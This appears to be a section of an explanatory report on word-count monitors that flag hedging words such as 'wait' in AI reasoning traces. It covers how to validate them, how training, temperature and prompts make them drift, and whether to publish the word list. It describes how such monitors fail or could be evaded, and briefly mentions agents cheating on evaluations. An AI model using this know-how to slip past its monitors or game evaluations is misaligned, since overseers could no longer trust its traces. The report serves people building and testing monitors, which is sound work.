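### Repeated attempts and human readers

The developer should next have the model answer some of the questions several times. If flagged and unflagged attempts at the same question are equally accurate, the list is detecting only which questions are hard.

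People should then check a random sample of all the traces, without knowing which ones the monitor flagged. In a typical sample of 400 from the hypothetical 10,000, the monitor would have flagged 96 traces, 24 of them with wrong answers, and 16 of the 304 unflagged traces would also have wrong answers. The monitor would therefore have flagged 24 of the 40 traces with wrong answers, or 60%. With so few wrong answers in the sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 45% to 74%.

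At a 1% error rate, a sample of 400 traces would contain about four errors, far too few to estimate what the list misses. The developer would have to check about 4,000 traces to find 40 errors. This problem makes any monitor for rare behaviour hard to test.

A language-model judge could do more of the reading, but people would have to check its labels too. Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with a manual check of 120 traces, and the two agreed on 95% of 720 yes-or-no decisions.

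Kou and colleagues got a more worrying result. Annotators with PhD-level training labelled 60 sentences from a model before and after reinforcement learning, marking whether each one revised an earlier step. Weighted to represent all sentences, their labels showed revisions rising from 1.3% before training to 15.9% after. On the same sentences, one language-model judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's showed a rise. The first judge agreed with the annotators moderately well on individual sentences, but its mistakes were concentrated in those from before training, which reversed the trend. The sample is small.

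### When the model changes

Suppose an update doubles the hedging in every trace without changing any answers. With the threshold still at 12, the monitor flags every trace that used to score above 6. If 90% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones used to score above 6, it flags 900 wrong answers and 4,950 right ones. The number of flags rises from 2,400 to 5,850, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 25% to 15%. The share of errors caught rises from 60% to 90%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would think the monitor had improved.

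Raising the threshold to 24 would restore the original results, but only because every score exactly doubled. Real changes can be less uniform. Kou and colleagues report that during reinforcement learning on mathematics, one version of OLMo-3, an open model, went from 4.9 uses of *wait* per 1,000 tokens to 12.4. The share written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma, fell from 89% to 38%. A program that searched only for that form would have counted about 4.4 uses per 1,000 tokens before training and 4.7 after, missing nearly all of the increase.

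The researchers also tested whether *wait* still indicated an error. They gave the model the first steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether the word appeared in the next two sentences.

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

False alarms became more common, but the word also became better at separating errors from correct steps. If one passage in ten contained an error, the share of alarms that were correct would rise from 21% to 24%. More hedging can therefore make a word either more informative or less informative, and the developer has to repeat the test to find out which.

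Training doesn't always change the rate much. In another version of OLMo-3, which had learned from reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, the rate only rose from 3.9 to 4.5. In a different experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write *wait* 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens, then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and *wait* no longer appeared at all in about 3 million tokens.

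A model's settings can also affect how often it uses a listed word. *Temperature* controls how random the model's word choices are. When Kou and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.6, the first OLMo-3 version wrote *wait* 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens instead of about 12. Perhaps it was repeating itself, since 29% of its responses reached the length limit. Prompts can also change the count. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) searched responses for seven types of reasoning phrase. In one comparison, the cue "Alright" raised the average number of types per response from 3.9 to 4.9.

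The developer should therefore record the model version, prompt, temperature and threshold alongside the list. The year labels in the Loughran-McDonald dictionary are a useful precedent, but yearly labels are too coarse for a model that can change within weeks.

These findings come from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from mathematics in English, with only one training run for each released model. Drift may be larger or smaller in frontier models.

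### What laboratories and evaluators have counted

Several developers and evaluators have published word counts, mostly to describe how training changed a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that counts of ten reflective words rose to five to seven times their earlier level during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Three experts each suggested words and then merged them into one list, which includes *wait*, *mistake*, *but* and *check*. According to Kou and colleagues, the counts were not adjusted for length, so longer traces could account for part of the rise.

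*SpatialOPSD* (2026) adjusts for length when it counts eight groups of words in a model's reasoning on the same 1,040 spatial puzzles before and after training. All eight became more common per 1,000 words and appeared in a larger share of traces. Numbered steps rose from 0.14 to 1.38 per 1,000 words. The paper warns that these counts describe the traces and are not evidence that the training improved the reasoning.

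OpenAI counted *goblin* in answers rather than reasoning traces, but its comparison of outputs for the same task is worth copying. Use of the word in GPT-5.4 Thinking later dropped because OpenAI had withdrawn the Nerdy personality, so a product change can be mistaken for a change in the model.

Evaluators also search *transcripts*, which record everything an AI agent writes and does during a test. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) generates thousands of them, each equivalent to dozens of pages, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. It worked with the company Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a free tool for analysing transcripts.

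Inspect Scout can search for fixed phrases, and Meridian Labs' documentation for it gives the example of finding refusals by searching for "cannot" and "too dangerous". Meridian Labs says a phrase search produces more false alarms than a language model but is far cheaper, and suggests running the phrase search first and passing the results to a language model.

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI centre used language models to look for cheating on evaluations because there were too many transcripts for people to read them all. A related NIST page describes a joint paper with UK AISI that recommends designing and validating such a tool in repeated rounds. This is sensible, but each round fits the tool more closely to the transcripts its designers have read, so they should keep a final sample that nobody looks at until the design is finished.

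### Which uses does the evidence support?

The best-supported use of the list is sorting traces for review. If the hypothetical developer has time to check 500 answers, 500 flagged ones will contain about 125 errors, while 500 random ones will contain about 50. At a 1% error rate, the figures are about 15 and 5. The list helps in both cases, even though most of the answers it flags are correct.

Word counts can also track changes in style between versions of a model. Both versions should answer the same questions with the same prompt and settings, and the results should include a count for each word. If *wait* becomes more frequent, the wording has changed, and a new test can show whether the word's meaning has changed too.

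The evidence doesn't support clearing a trace just because it contains no listed word. *SELFDOUBT* makes the strongest argument for doing so. It proposes accepting an answer immediately if its trace has no hedges, since 96% of such answers were right. But Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven such traces out of 775, too few to show whether the rule works for that model. The researchers therefore switch the rule off for a model if fewer than four of its 90 sample traces have no hedges.

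That precaution doesn't help if a model stops hedging. After reinforcement learning, Kou and colleagues' small model no longer wrote *wait*, but about 22% of its answers were still wrong. A rule that cleared every trace without *wait* would have accepted all of those wrong answers. *SELFDOUBT* used a broader vocabulary, but it didn't test what happens when a model's style changes. It also covered only multiple-choice questions, and its 96% figure isn't evidence about deception.

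### Should the list be public?

Publishing a list lets other people find its mistakes. An outsider who couldn't see the words couldn't check whether *likely* was measuring doubt or probability. The University of Notre Dame offers the Loughran-McDonald dictionary free for academic research, and according to its page, the finance professor Cam Harvey and others suggested some of the changes to the dictionary.

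The risk is that developers will use the list to train a model, even if they have no wish to evade a monitor. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* uses its word list to penalise excessive reflection during training, so that models reason more efficiently. A model trained this way would probably score low on any monitor that counted the same words, whether or not it had become more certain.

Keeping the word list secret would offer little protection, because the words are easy to guess. *SELFDOUBT* began by asking several language models for words that express uncertainty and kept those that most of them suggested. A model that can write the list on request doesn't need to find it in its training data. Kou and colleagues considered whether their results might help someone evade a monitor, but decided that the benefit to people who build monitors was greater, since the drift they found happens without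 an adversary.

A sensible compromise is to publish the words, the date, the method and the measured error rates, but keep the labelled test traces private. A model trained on those traces could do unusually well on them, which would lead the developer to underestimate the model's errors on other traces. The published file could also include a unique string of characters so that developers can find copies and leave them out of training data.

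Developers should filter the word list file out of the training data but keep other examples that contain the listed words. OpenAI removed training examples that contained creature words, which was reasonable for *goblin*. Removing every example that contained *perhaps* would change how the model expresses doubt, which is what the list is supposed to measure.
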